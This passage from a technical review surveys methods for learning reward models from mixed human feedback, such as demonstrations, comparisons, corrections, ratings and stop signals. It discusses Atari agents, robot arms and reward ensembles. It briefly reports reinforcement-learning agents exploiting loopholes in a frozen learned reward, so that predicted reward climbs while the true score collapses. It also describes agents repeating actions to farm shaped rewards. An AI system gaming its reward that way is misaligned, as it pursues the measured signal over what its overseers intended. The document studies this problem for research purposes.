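| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
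| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where the agent has to travel a long way before it earns any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. If the agent never finds a reward, its clips are all equally useless, and an annotator has nothing to compare. This reason for starting with demonstrations is separate from the argument about bits. In Enduro, Breakout and Seaquest, the agent scored higher without demonstrations.

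According to the paper's abstract, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but according to the results section, it did so in every game except Private Eye, which would make eight. In six games, it was ahead even with the smallest budget, 1,133 comparisons. In Private Eye, comparisons badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the automatic labels were also used.

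Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, brought a clear improvement, which fits Palan and colleagues' advice to start with one. Unlike Bıyık and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues drew the clips for comparison at random, because choosing them by the reward model's uncertainty had not helped. The questions stayed relevant because the clips came from the agent's current behavior.

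When researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, the agent found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its predicted reward climbed while its true score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, an annotator could mark down each exploit as it appeared, and the true score dropped only temporarily. Comparisons therefore correct exploits as well as refine the reward estimate, so they need to continue until the agent finishes training.

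Real annotators did about as well as the program in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also tried to help by marking down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive.

### Later versions, and a guarantee

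Some later methods learn from demonstrations and comparisons together instead of in two stages. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator can't tell apart from them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) adds comparisons, so that a single discriminator learns from both types of feedback.

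*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapted the idea to generate difficult traffic for training a driving agent. Recorded traffic served as the demonstrations, and the driving agent's returns determined which traffic was preferred. Agents trained on this traffic had a crash rate of 0.291, compared with 0.344 for agents trained on replayed recordings. The crash rate was 0.378 with a different method, which built its preference pairs once and never updated them. No person gave any feedback, so the study is only weak evidence of how well the discriminator works with human teachers.

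Macuglia and colleagues provide what the recipe had lacked, a proof that demonstrations reduce the regret of the comparison stage. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, fits a policy that copies the demonstrator and a model of how the environment responds. It then draws a boundary around the copied policy, which contains every policy whose trajectories are statistically close to those of the copy. The boundary tightens in proportion to 1/√n as the number of demonstrations n grows. In the comparison stage, the learner may only try policies inside it. After T comparisons, with high probability, the total regret is at most of the order of

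√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the demonstrator makes any of the moves they ever make. The formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors. With T = 1,000, the factor √log(1 + T/n) is 2.1 for 10 demonstrations, 0.8 for 1,000 and 0.1 for 100,000, so this part of the bound shrinks slowly until demonstrations outnumber comparisons.

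In two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot-control tasks, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than either imitation or comparisons alone. Its theoretical guarantee requires an optimal demonstrator, known features and a linear reward. Enough demonstrations from such a demonstrator would make imitation nearly perfect without any comparisons. The theorem shows how demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed, but not how comparisons could help a learner outperform a mediocre demonstrator, which is what most people want from them.

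### When the demonstration is poor

In the earlier example, a joystick slip makes a "clearance" person demonstrate the fast route, which at β = 2 leaves the odds at 7.4 to 1 for "speed" over "clearance". If the person then compares the wide and fast routes with 80% accuracy, and the learner knows that accuracy, each answer of "wide" divides the odds by 4 and each answer of "fast" multiplies them by 4. On average, two or three questions bring the odds back to even.

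If the person makes the same slip in three demonstrations, the odds reach 403 to 1, and undoing the slips takes about seven questions. This is probably close to what went wrong with the three demonstrations in the reaching task. If the learner had used β = 0.5 for demonstrations, one correct answer would have been enough to reverse one slip.

How quickly the learner recovers from a poor demonstration also depends on the questions the person is asked. Palan and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations, started the learner from the worst one, and compared the standard method with a variant called iterated correction. The variant shows the person the demonstration alongside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next round.

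From the poor start, the standard method needed about 20 questions in the landing task and far more than 25 in driving to match what iterated correction achieved in ten. From the best of the 100 demonstrations, it needed about 15 in landing and 20 in driving. Keeping the demonstration among the options helps because new trajectories will often beat a bad demonstration, and each time they do, the learner gets direct evidence against its starting point.

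A learner that uses demonstrations to limit which policies it tries cannot recover in this way. BRIDGE never tries a policy outside its boundary, so if the boundary is too tight and excludes the best policy, comparisons cannot lead BRIDGE to it. In Macuglia and colleagues' tests, performance depended on the boundary's radius, and weaker demonstrations produced a less useful boundary.

Throughout training, a term in the loss function of Ibarz and colleagues' agent pulled it towards the demonstrator's moves. This held the agent back in Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor. In Breakout, the harm came from automatic labels that marked the demonstrator's clips as better, even though the demonstrator never used the game's best strategy of tunnelling behind the wall. When the researchers faded out the imitation term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private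 Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

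## Can one neural reward model be trained on every feedback type at once?

A learner can train a single neural network on all the feedback together, instead of using demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. The network takes in a state and outputs a reward, so the designer doesn't need to list in advance the features people might care about. But training lowers a single number, the loss, so a push on an arm, a full demonstration and a click all need sensible weights within it.

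*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) converts every human response into comparisons. In MAVRL, Baur and colleagues keep a separate likelihood for each feedback type and argue that the types then don't need to be balanced by hand.

### Turning every response into comparisons

Mehta and Losey's network gives each state a reward between −1 and 1, and R(ξ) is the sum of those rewards along the trajectory ξ. A comparison supplies a winner and a loser. A demonstration supplies only a winner, so the learner invents the losers by bending the demonstrated trajectory:

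ξ̃ = ξ + Mλ

Here λ is a list of random numbers, one per time step, and the matrix M spreads each number smoothly over the neighbouring steps. The result looks like the same motion with a gentle detour. The learner assumes the person's own motion is better than each altered version.

A correction produces two sorts of comparison. The stretch of motion that the person corrected should beat the stretch the robot was following, and it should also beat random bends of itself. All of these comparisons go through the Bradley-Terry formula with β left out, which gives P(x ≻ y), the probability that x is better than y. The loss has one term per feedback type:

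- Demonstrations: L_D = −Σ E[log P(ξ_d ≻ ξ̃_d)]
- Corrections: L_C = −Σ { log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ_r) + E[log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ̃_c)] }
- Comparisons: L_Q = −Σ log P(ξ_i ≻ ξ_j)

The subscripts d, c and r mark a demonstration, a correction and the robot's original motion, and E averages over the random bends. The total loss is L_D + L_C + L_Q. If the network gives a demonstration a reward of 2 and a bent copy a reward of 1, it predicts the person's choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the demonstration's reward up and the copy's down.

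Comparing a demonstration with bent copies of itself avoids the sum over every possible motion that makes exact inference from demonstrations so slow. But the network then learns only how the demonstration compares with similar motions. If someone steers the delivery robot down the middle corridor, the bent copies all stay in that corridor, so the network would learn to reward driving smoothly down the middle without learning that the middle route is better than the wide one. This probably matters less for a robot arm in open space, where a series of gentle bends can reach most of the alternatives. Clumsy demonstrations are also a problem, because some of the bent copies will be better than the original and the loss will lower their reward anyway.

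Mehta and Losey train three copies of the network, average them, and retrain after every new piece of feedback. The robot can ask the person to compare two trajectories that the copies disagree about, using the same expected-information-gain formula as Bıyık and colleagues. The robot turns the reward into motion by solving an optimization problem with a fixed start and, if there is one, a fixed goal. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, because the arm would then try out bad motions next to a person.

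### What the sampling rates decide

At each update the learner draws N_d comparisons from the demonstrations, N_c from the corrections and N_q from the person's rankings. The three terms in the loss have no explicit weights, but Mehta and Losey note that these numbers adjust the relative weight of each feedback type. They choose the numbers to give all three types equal importance.

How often the learner samples each kind of feedback can change what the robot does, even when the feedback itself stays the same. Suppose someone demonstrates the middle route and later picks the wide route over the fast one. For simplicity, let the demonstration's alternatives be the other two routes. At β = 1, the demonstration's two comparisons have a joint probability of 0.302 under "balanced" and 0.284 under "clearance", so the demonstration only slightly favors "balanced". The later choice has a probability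 of 0.50 under "balanced" and 0.73 under "clearance". If the learner samples both sources equally often, "clearance" fits best and the robot takes the wide route. If it samples the demonstration's comparisons seven times as often as the later choice, "balanced" fits best and the robot takes the middle route.

Sampling a fixed number per type also makes the weight of each piece of feedback depend on how many others of that type the person has given. As printed, the algorithm uses all N_q draws on a person's only ranking, but if they have given twenty rankings, each gets about a twentieth of the draws. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of feedback would add its own evidence in full.

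### Tests on robot arms

Mehta and Losey first had 15 simulated people teach a seven-joint arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. Each learner received six pieces of feedback. The learner that got two of each type had lower regret than every learner that got only one or two types (p < 0.05). Among the learners missing at least one type, those trained on corrections alone or on corrections and demonstrations did better than the rest. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot updates between corrections but receives all the demonstrations at once. So some of the benefit comes from teaching in rounds, and would probably appear with any type of feedback given in response to the robot's latest attempt.

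They then recruited 15 people to teach a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: moving a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping then pouring. Each person used the joint method and three others, again giving six pieces of feedback with each. The other methods were behavioural cloning, which copies the person's motions without learning a reward, adversarial imitation learning, and the two-stage method that Ibarz and colleagues built for Atari games. The joint method had significantly lower regret than all three on the keep-away task. On the other two tasks, its regret was significantly lower than that of adversarial imitation learning and the Atari method, but not that of behavioural cloning.

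Participants rated the joint method as better at learning the task than each rival (p < 0.05). They preferred it for future use over adversarial learning and the Atari method, but not significantly over behavioural cloning (p = 0.35). They didn't find it significantly easier, and they didn't like giving several types of feedback more than using the other methods. Speed may have influenced the ratings, because the joint method and behavioural cloning took about 10 minutes from teaching to a finished motion, while the other two took more than 15.

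The comparison also puts the rival methods at a disadvantage. Ibarz and colleagues gave their Atari agents up to 6,800 comparisons, but here their method got two demonstrations and four comparisons. The study doesn't test the joint method with a single feedback type, so the evidence that mixing types helps comes from the simulation.

A neural network that starts without features can do worse than a method that is given the right ones. With 500 simulated people, each giving one demonstration and ten comparisons, DemPref (the method of Palan and colleagues) beat the network when DemPref had all three features in the reward. When Mehta and Losey removed one feature, DemPref got worse as the comparisons came in, because it had to fit each answer with the remaining features, and the network did better. A similar test with corrections and 20 rounds of feedback gave the same pattern. The network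 tied or lost when the other methods had every feature, and tied or won when they were missing one. A team that knows which features matter in a task should probably specify them, and use a network when it doesn't know.

Mehta and Losey also describe a case where their method would learn the wrong reward. If a person can't reach the far side of the table, all their demonstrations stop short, and the loss trains the model to score stopping short above every nearby alternative. The same person could easily compare two motions that do reach the far side. Mehta and Losey suggest that a future learner might identify which feedback type is biased.

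### One reward network, one likelihood per type

MAVRL stands for multi-feedback amortized variational reward learning. It is variational in the same way as AVRIL, and "amortized" means that one network produces the approximate posterior for any state and action without a new calculation each time. A training step goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a batch of responses from each feedback type and splits the trajectories into steps.
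2. For each step, the reward network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The learner draws a reward from that bell curve, R = μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. A value network outputs the action value Q(s, a) for each action.
4. The learner computes the log-probability of every response with that type's own likelihood. Comparisons and ratings use the drawn rewards, added up along each trajectory. Demonstrations and stops use the action values.
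5. The learner adds up the log-probabilities, includes two regularizing terms, and adjusts both networks to raise the total.

The total is

Σ E[log P(response | R, Q)] − λ_KL · KL(q ‖ prior) + λ_TD · L_TD

where the sum runs over the feedback types, E averages over the responses of that type and over the drawn rewards, and q is the distribution that the reward network outputs.

The KL term measures how far q has moved from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Where the feedback provides no evidence about a state, this term keeps q close to the prior, so the variance stays large. Where there is evidence, q moves away from the prior because the gain in log-probability is larger than the KL penalty.

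L_TD connects the reward network to the value network. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so the value network implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, a′). If the value network gives 5 for this step and 4 for the next, and γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 1.4. L_TD is the log-probability of that 1.4 under the reward network's bell curve, so it is higher when the two networks agree more closely. Using L_TD replaces the planning problem that PolicyWalk had to solve for every candidate reward.

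MAVRL gives each state and action its own bell curve over reward, so it can't represent a link between two rewards. A person who picks the wide route over the fast one shows that the wide route is worth more, whatever the two values are. The network can raise one mean above the other, but the curves will still overlap unless it makes them too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues found that posteriors from AVRIL, whose design MAVRL extends, were too narrow, so MAVRL's variances need the same check against a slower, exact method.

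### Does this remove the weights?

In a conference lay summary of the work, Baur and colleagues write that the model "figures out for itself how much each feedback type should count". As with the exact posterior, every term in the sum is a log-probability, so no term needs rescaling. This is a good argument, but some choices still act like weights.

The likelihoods include noise settings, such as the β values that Baur and colleagues fixed by hand. They say a learner could infer these instead.

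λ_TD looks like a technical setting, but it also balances the types. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops contain action values and no rewards, so these two types can affect the reward network only through L_TD. Raising λ_TD strengthens their pull compared with comparisons and ratings, which reach the reward directly. Baur and colleagues report that demonstrations and stops need a λ_TD above zero, and that performance is stable over a broad range of values. That is reassuring, although it means that the weighting isn't very sensitive, not that it's absent.

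The averages in the formula are harder to reconcile with the claim. Bayes' rule adds up the log-probabilities of all the responses, while the printed objective averages them within each type and then adds the averages. In the grid worlds, the 64 comparisons together therefore count as much as one typical comparison, but the single demonstration keeps its full weight. This multiplies the demonstration's influence by 64 relative to each comparison and by 256 relative to each of the 256 stops. Tuning also tried the method with and without an option called importance weighting, which may correct for this, but the paper doesn't explain it. If the option doesn't correct for it, MAVRL has a hidden weighting similar to the one Baur and colleagues criticize in Mehta and Losey's method.

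Baur and colleagues' code release lists 66 separate hyperparameter searches for each of the two main sets of results, one for every pairing of six environments with eleven combinations of feedback types. Each search covers λ_TD, λ_KL, the network size and the training settings. In the equal-budget test, each search tried between 125 and 200 configurations and scored them by the resulting agent's return under the true reward. Someone learning from real people doesn't have the true reward, so they would need another way to choose a configuration.

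### Results in six environments

The tests used three grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). After learning each reward, Baur and colleagues trained an agent on it and measured the agent's return under the true reward. Scores are averages over ten runs, scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward.

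| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
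| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

Training on all four types together was best or near best in four of the six environments. No single type did well everywhere, and combining them helped most in the grid with traps, where demonstrations and stops were weak. In two of the three control tasks, almost everything scored above 90, so those two tasks are little help in choosing which feedback to use.

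The exception is LunarLander, where demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and adding 256 comparisons, 256 ratings and 256 stops lowered the score to 93.5. In exact Bayesian inference with the right response models, extra feedback shouldn't make a learner worse on average. The feedback here came from the same kinds of formula that the learner assumed, so the loss probably comes from the approximation, the training or the tuning. Baur and colleagues also found that all four types scored 112.4 with only 256 responses in total when the search could choose the mix, which supports this explanation.

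Maps of the learned reward in the grid world with traps show why combining the feedback types helps. With demonstrations, the reward was uncertain everywhere off the expert's path. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high rewards for squares that agents just passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, while stops identified the bad areas.

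Good behaviour didn't require an accurate reward, however. Baur and colleagues also measured EPIC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two reward functions differ only by shaping, scale or a constant. With all four types, it was 0.48 in the grid with a cliff, 0.38 in the sparse one and 0.52 in the one with traps. Each was the lowest or second-lowest of all the combinations, but they are still far from 0, so the paper's description of the combined reward as "high fidelity" is generous. Although the agent took the right path in those grids, the reward might still mislead it elsewhere.

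### The same budget, split or spent on one type

In the main test, combining four feedback types also meant using more feedback. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave every combination the same total of 64 responses, or 256 in LunarLander, and the search determined how to divide them among the types.

| Environment | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
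| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |

In the three grid worlds, spreading 64 responses over four feedback types was no better than using the best single type, and in two of them it was clearly worse. Pairing demonstrations with ratings worked very well in two grids. On Acrobot and CartPole every combination scored above 97, and on LunarLander demonstrations alone were again the best, at 115.7. These results support the paper's conclusion that the types complement each other when the pairs are well chosen, but they don't support using every type on a small budget.

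These numbers are noisy. With 64 responses in the cliff grid, ratings alone scored 41.1 in one test and 61.6 in the other. The standard errors in the cliff and sparse grids were mostly between 8 and 12 points, so only the larger gaps mean much. The budget also equalizes the number of responses but not the work people do, since a full demonstration and one press of a stop button each count as one response.

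### Against sampling and averaging

MCMC took about 155 seconds per reward model in the grid worlds, compared with under 5 seconds for MAVRL. Baur and colleagues report that MAVRL performed as well as MCMC or better. MCMC could not be used for the control tasks because it needs planning at each step, while MAVRL took about 47 seconds on LunarLander.

They also compared MAVRL with a plain average of reward models trained separately on each type, a simplified version of the approach that Metz and colleagues studied. The average scored 94.1 in the sparse grid, 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the grid with traps and 59.9 on LunarLander, while the joint model scored 100, 100, 95.3 and 93.5 in the main test. Averaging came close only in the sparse grid. This is decent evidence for training jointly, although a plain average is the weakest way to combine separate models.

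Baur and colleagues also tested how well the learned rewards worked when the environment changed. They kept the reward fixed and retrained the agent with more random movement, an unbalanced pendulum, or stronger gravity and wind. In the grids and on Acrobot, agents using the combined reward lost performance more slowly than agents using a single-type reward. On LunarLander, the reward from demonstrations alone was about as robust as the combined one, and an agent that simply imitated the expert did badly.

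### When one type is corrupt

The misleading β values described earlier were part of a wider test in which Baur and colleagues corrupted each feedback type in turn without telling the learner. They also added heavy noise to the ratings and simulated people who pressed stop far less readily than the learner assumed. The table shows the share of its normal return that each learner kept in the cliff, sparse and trap grids, in that order.

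| Corrupted type | Learner with that type alone | Learner with all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79%, 25%, 55% | 90%, 90%, 96% |
| Demonstrations | 19%, 10%, 93% | 38%, 50%, 77% |
| Ratings | 72%, 51%, 59% | 100%, 100%, 105% |
| Stops | 35%, 22%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 105% |
| All four | – | 43%, 50%, 56% |

(The 93% and 100% for single types in the trap grid mean little, because those learners were already doing badly there.)

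Corrupting the comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the return of the learner trained on all four feedback types by at most 10%. In the cliff and sparse grids, corrupting only the demonstrations lowered it as much as corrupting all four types. If the averages in the objective work as printed, this is partly because the one demonstration has as much weight as all the comparisons together. The test is worth repeating with a sum over responses in place of the averages.

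The test covers only random errors. Real people also make consistent errors, like the person who can't reach across the table, and more feedback doesn't cancel them out. Baur and colleagues name this as a limitation, because a program generated all their feedback. Their likelihood for demonstrations also sums over every possible action, which is easy when an agent chooses between a few buttons but would need an approximation for a robot arm that can move each joint at any speed.

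### Joint reward models that watch robot video

Recent work on general-purpose robot rewards also trains one network on demonstrations and comparisons, but connects them more loosely. *Robometer* (2026) takes an instruction and recordings of a robot as input. From expert demonstrations, it learns to estimate the robot's progress through the task in each frame, with the last frame counting as 1. Each estimate is a probability distribution over ten equal ranges of progress. From pairs of trajectories, a separate output learns to pick the one that follows the instruction better.

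Demonstrations here serve as progress labels, so the network doesn't need a model of how people choose their actions or an estimate of β. That makes demonstrations much easier to use at scale. However, some operators kept recording for several frames after finishing the task, so the developers had to look at ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

MAVRL fits a single reward function to both the demonstrations and the comparisons. *Robometer* uses separate outputs on top of shared layers to estimate progress and to choose between trajectories. Training on comparisons can improve the shared layers, but it doesn't force the progress estimates to agree with the comparisons, so the network could rank one trajectory higher and still estimate more progress for the other. The comparisons are meant to teach the network subtler differences in quality, because expert recordings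 contain only progress that ends in success.

*Event2Reward* (2026) compares its method with alternatives, including a variant trained on progress and comparisons. It tests this variant on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and separately checks whether it learned to rank pairs of trajectories it hadn't seen. This check helps explain failures, because an agent can fail either when the network hasn't learned the comparisons or when learning them doesn't improve the reward. The labels in this check came from whether each recorded attempt succeeded, so no person judged how well the robot did the task. The error ranges come from a single trained reward model, and another training run could give a different result.

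## What happens when each feedback type gets its own reward model?

The feedback types in *Robometer* share most of one network, whereas reward models trained separately on each type share nothing. The simplest way to combine separate models is to give the agent the average of their outputs at every step. Baur and colleagues, whose joint model beat such an average, attribute the gap to separately trained models mixing signals with "different scales and shaping". They are right about scale, but shaping causes harm in a less obvious way.

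### Scale and offset

Suppose one reward model learned from scores out of ten and another from comparisons, and they disagree about the delivery robot's routes. To standardize a model's outputs, the learner subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

| Route | Rating model | Comparison model | Plain average | Average after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −0.09 |
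| Middle | 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| Wide | 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | −0.19 |

With the plain average, the robot takes the fast route, which the rating model scores highest, only because marks out of ten are bigger numbers than the other model's scores. Once the scores are standardized, the robot takes the middle route, which both models rank second.

An offset is harmless when the team averages the models' scores, because it moves every route's average by the same amount. It matters if the team takes the median or the minimum instead, which people do to guard against one model's mistakes. Training on comparisons doesn't determine a model's offset for each prompt, so the minimum may just pick whichever model has the lowest offset. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this with a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Training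 on labels for single answers does determine the offset.

Standardizing also causes problems. A reward of −1 for every step until arrival teaches the robot to hurry, but subtracting the mean of −1 leaves every step with a reward of 0, so the robot has no reason to hurry. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards evidence about reliability. If a comparison model assumes β = 1 and the person answers almost at random, the model's outputs end up close together. Standardizing stretches them to the same spread as the outputs of a model trained on a careful person's answers.

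Even so, some scaling is better than none. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains a language model on two automatic rewards, reports lower accuracy when the rewards are added and then normalized than when each is normalized first. With the rewards added first, one outweighed the other in the training signal by about a factor of ten. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also normalizes each of its three rewards separately before combining them.

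### Shaping

The next example has two routes of two steps each, with no discounting. Model A assigns more total reward to the middle route, and Model B to the wide one. The last column shows Model B with a potential of 10 at the junction, which adds 10 to the reward for entering the junction and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it.

| Step | Model A | Model B | Model B with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
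| Lobby to junction | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Junction to office | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Lobby to wide corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide corridor to office | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for the middle route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the wide route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the four steps | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7.09 |

The shaping has no effect in a plain average. The wide route earns 1 and the middle route earns 0.5 with any version of Model B, because the bonus and the penalty still cancel.

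This no longer holds after standardizing. Model A then favours the middle route by 1 / 0.43 = 2.3. The unshaped Model B favours the wide route by 2 / 0.50 = 4.0, so the robot goes wide. The shaped version favours the wide route by only 2 / 7.09 = 0.3, so the robot takes the middle route. Shaping made Model B's step rewards vary more, and dividing by their larger spread shrank the model's preference for the wide route.

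A learner could try to strip out the shaping first. EPIC distance, which Baur and colleagues used to compare rewards, does this by converting each reward to a standard form. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the conversion evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023), another way of comparing rewards, describes rescaling each reward so that the best and worst policies' returns differ by 1. That would give both versions of Model B the same weight, but the learner would have to solve reinforcement learning problems to find the best and worst policies under every model.

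### Six simulated feedback types

Metz and colleagues ran the largest test of separate models, using ten simulated environments. Six are locomotion tasks in which a figure such as a two-legged walker learns to move, one is a robot-arm task and three are driving tasks. Programs with access to the true reward or to trained expert agents generated the feedback. Each feedback type covered either 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, taken from agents at many stages of training, or 10,000 clusters of similar steps.

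The clusters belong to two feedback types outside the usual five. In a description, the person scores a kind of situation ("steps like these are worth 3"), and in a descriptive comparison, the person says which of two kinds is better.

| Feedback type | Training example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A segment with a mark from 1 to 10 | Squared gap between the mark and the summed rewards |
| Comparison | Two segments, the one with the higher return labelled better | Cross-entropy |
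| Demonstration | An expert segment, labelled better than random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a segment from the same start, labelled better than the original | Cross-entropy |
| Description | A cluster with its average true reward | Squared gap between the two rewards |
| Descriptive comparison | Two clusters, one labelled better | Cross-entropy |

Cross-entropy here is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the labelled winner.

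These losses produce outputs on very different scales. A rating model spreads at most 10 points over 50 steps, or at most 0.2 a step. A description model predicts the true reward of a step. The experts in HalfCheetah, a running task, earned about 5,200 over a 1,000-step episode, or about 5 a step. Without rescaling, the description model would outweigh the rating model by about 25 to 1.

With error-free feedback, at least some types matched the expert agents in three environments, but in Swimmer and Ant every type fell well short of training on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally did best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. The result for descriptions is less impressive than it sounds because labelling ten thousand clusters with their average reward comes close to giving the learner the reward function. Metz and colleagues concede that real people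 would find such labels hard to supply.

### Noise, and a misleading correlation

Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. They added noise to the underlying returns and computed the feedback from the noisy values, so a rating could move up or down the scale, and a comparison flipped if the noise changed the order of the returns. Comparisons between nearly equal returns therefore flipped most often. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions instead of having a clumsy expert play the task again, so the errors don't build up over a trajectory as a real person's would.

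Noise generally lowered the correlation between the learned and the true reward. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons, fell less for descriptions, and changed little for demonstrations, where it was already low. Noise harmed the agents less than the reward models, and moderate noise even improved some agents, particularly those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it acts as label smoothing, reducing the influence of pairs that were almost equal. All these errors were random, though, and with 10,000 labels random errors largely average out.

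The correlation between the learned and true rewards also predicted agent performance poorly. In Humanoid, agents came close to the expert although the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one, especially for demonstrations. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

Shaping accounts for at least part of this. Over the four steps in the shaping table, the two versions of Model B have a correlation of 0.07, yet they give every route the same total. A high correlation can mislead in the other direction. Metz and colleagues computed it on held-out data, but an agent in training goes wherever the learned reward is highest, including places the data never covered. A team therefore can't safely choose an ensemble's members or their weights by correlation, and has to train agents and look at what they do.

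### Two ensembles

Metz and colleagues combined their six models in two ways. Both start by standardizing each model's output with a running mean and standard deviation. The first takes the plain average. The second gives more weight to models that are more certain about the current step:

r(s, a) = Σ (μᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ), summing over the six models

Each model is an ensemble of four overlapping sub-networks, where μᵢ is the mean of their predictions and σᵢ is the standard deviation. If one model predicts 1 with σ = 0.1 and another predicts 0 with σ = 0.4, the weights are 10 and 2.5 and the result is 0.8, where a plain average would give 0.5. The σ has to be rescaled along with the reward, or the rating model's σ would be too low merely because its outputs are small.

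In HalfCheetah, over 12 runs, the combined models matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average of the single types. That is useful to a team that doesn't know in advance which type will work. In Walker2d, the combined models did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues call the approach a proof of concept and suspect that the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

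Weights that change from step to step also stop shaping rewards from cancelling, a problem the plain average avoids. Suppose the shaped Model B gets 80% of the weight as the robot enters the junction and 40% as it leaves. Entering adds 8 and leaving subtracts only 4, so the robot gains 4 by passing through a junction that nobody cares about, and it could go in and out repeatedly to gain more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a similar example of a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over.

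An appendix reports earlier trials of smaller combinations in HalfCheetah, with four runs each and feedback on single steps. Every pair that left out corrections, the weakest type there, scored higher than both of its members, and some pairs matched an agent trained on the true reward. Combinations of three types without corrections also did well, while four types with corrections did relatively poorly. This fits a weakness of averaging, which doesn't reduce the weight of a bad model. But the researchers knew which type was bad because they could score the agents on the true reward. A team working with real people would need another way to identify it.

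The same trials compared single networks with small ensembles within each feedback type. The ensembles greatly helped agents trained on comparisons and descriptions, but hurt those trained on ratings, demonstrations and corrections.

### Confident and wrong

Inverse-uncertainty weighting is supposed to identify the bad reward model without access to the true reward. It can do this if the model is bad because it had too little training data. For example, sub-networks trained on demonstrations will probably disagree away from the demonstrated path, so the weight there shifts to feedback types that cover those states.

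A consistent mistake has the opposite effect. Suppose the person with the wrong idea about the fast corridor has rated thousands of recordings. The sub-networks all learn the same low value for the fast route, say −1 with σ = 0.1. A few demonstrations from a better-informed colleague give the correct value, +1, with σ = 0.4. The plain average is 0, and the weighted average is (−10 + 2.5) / 12.5 = −0.6. If four times as many of the biased ratings halve the rating model's σ, its weight doubles and the weighted average falls to −0.78, even further from the correct value.

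Random feedback can also make the weights misleading. If someone answers comparisons by tossing a coin, then with enough answers every sub-network learns to rate all trajectories about equally. Their predictions agree, so σ is small even though the feedback contained no information.

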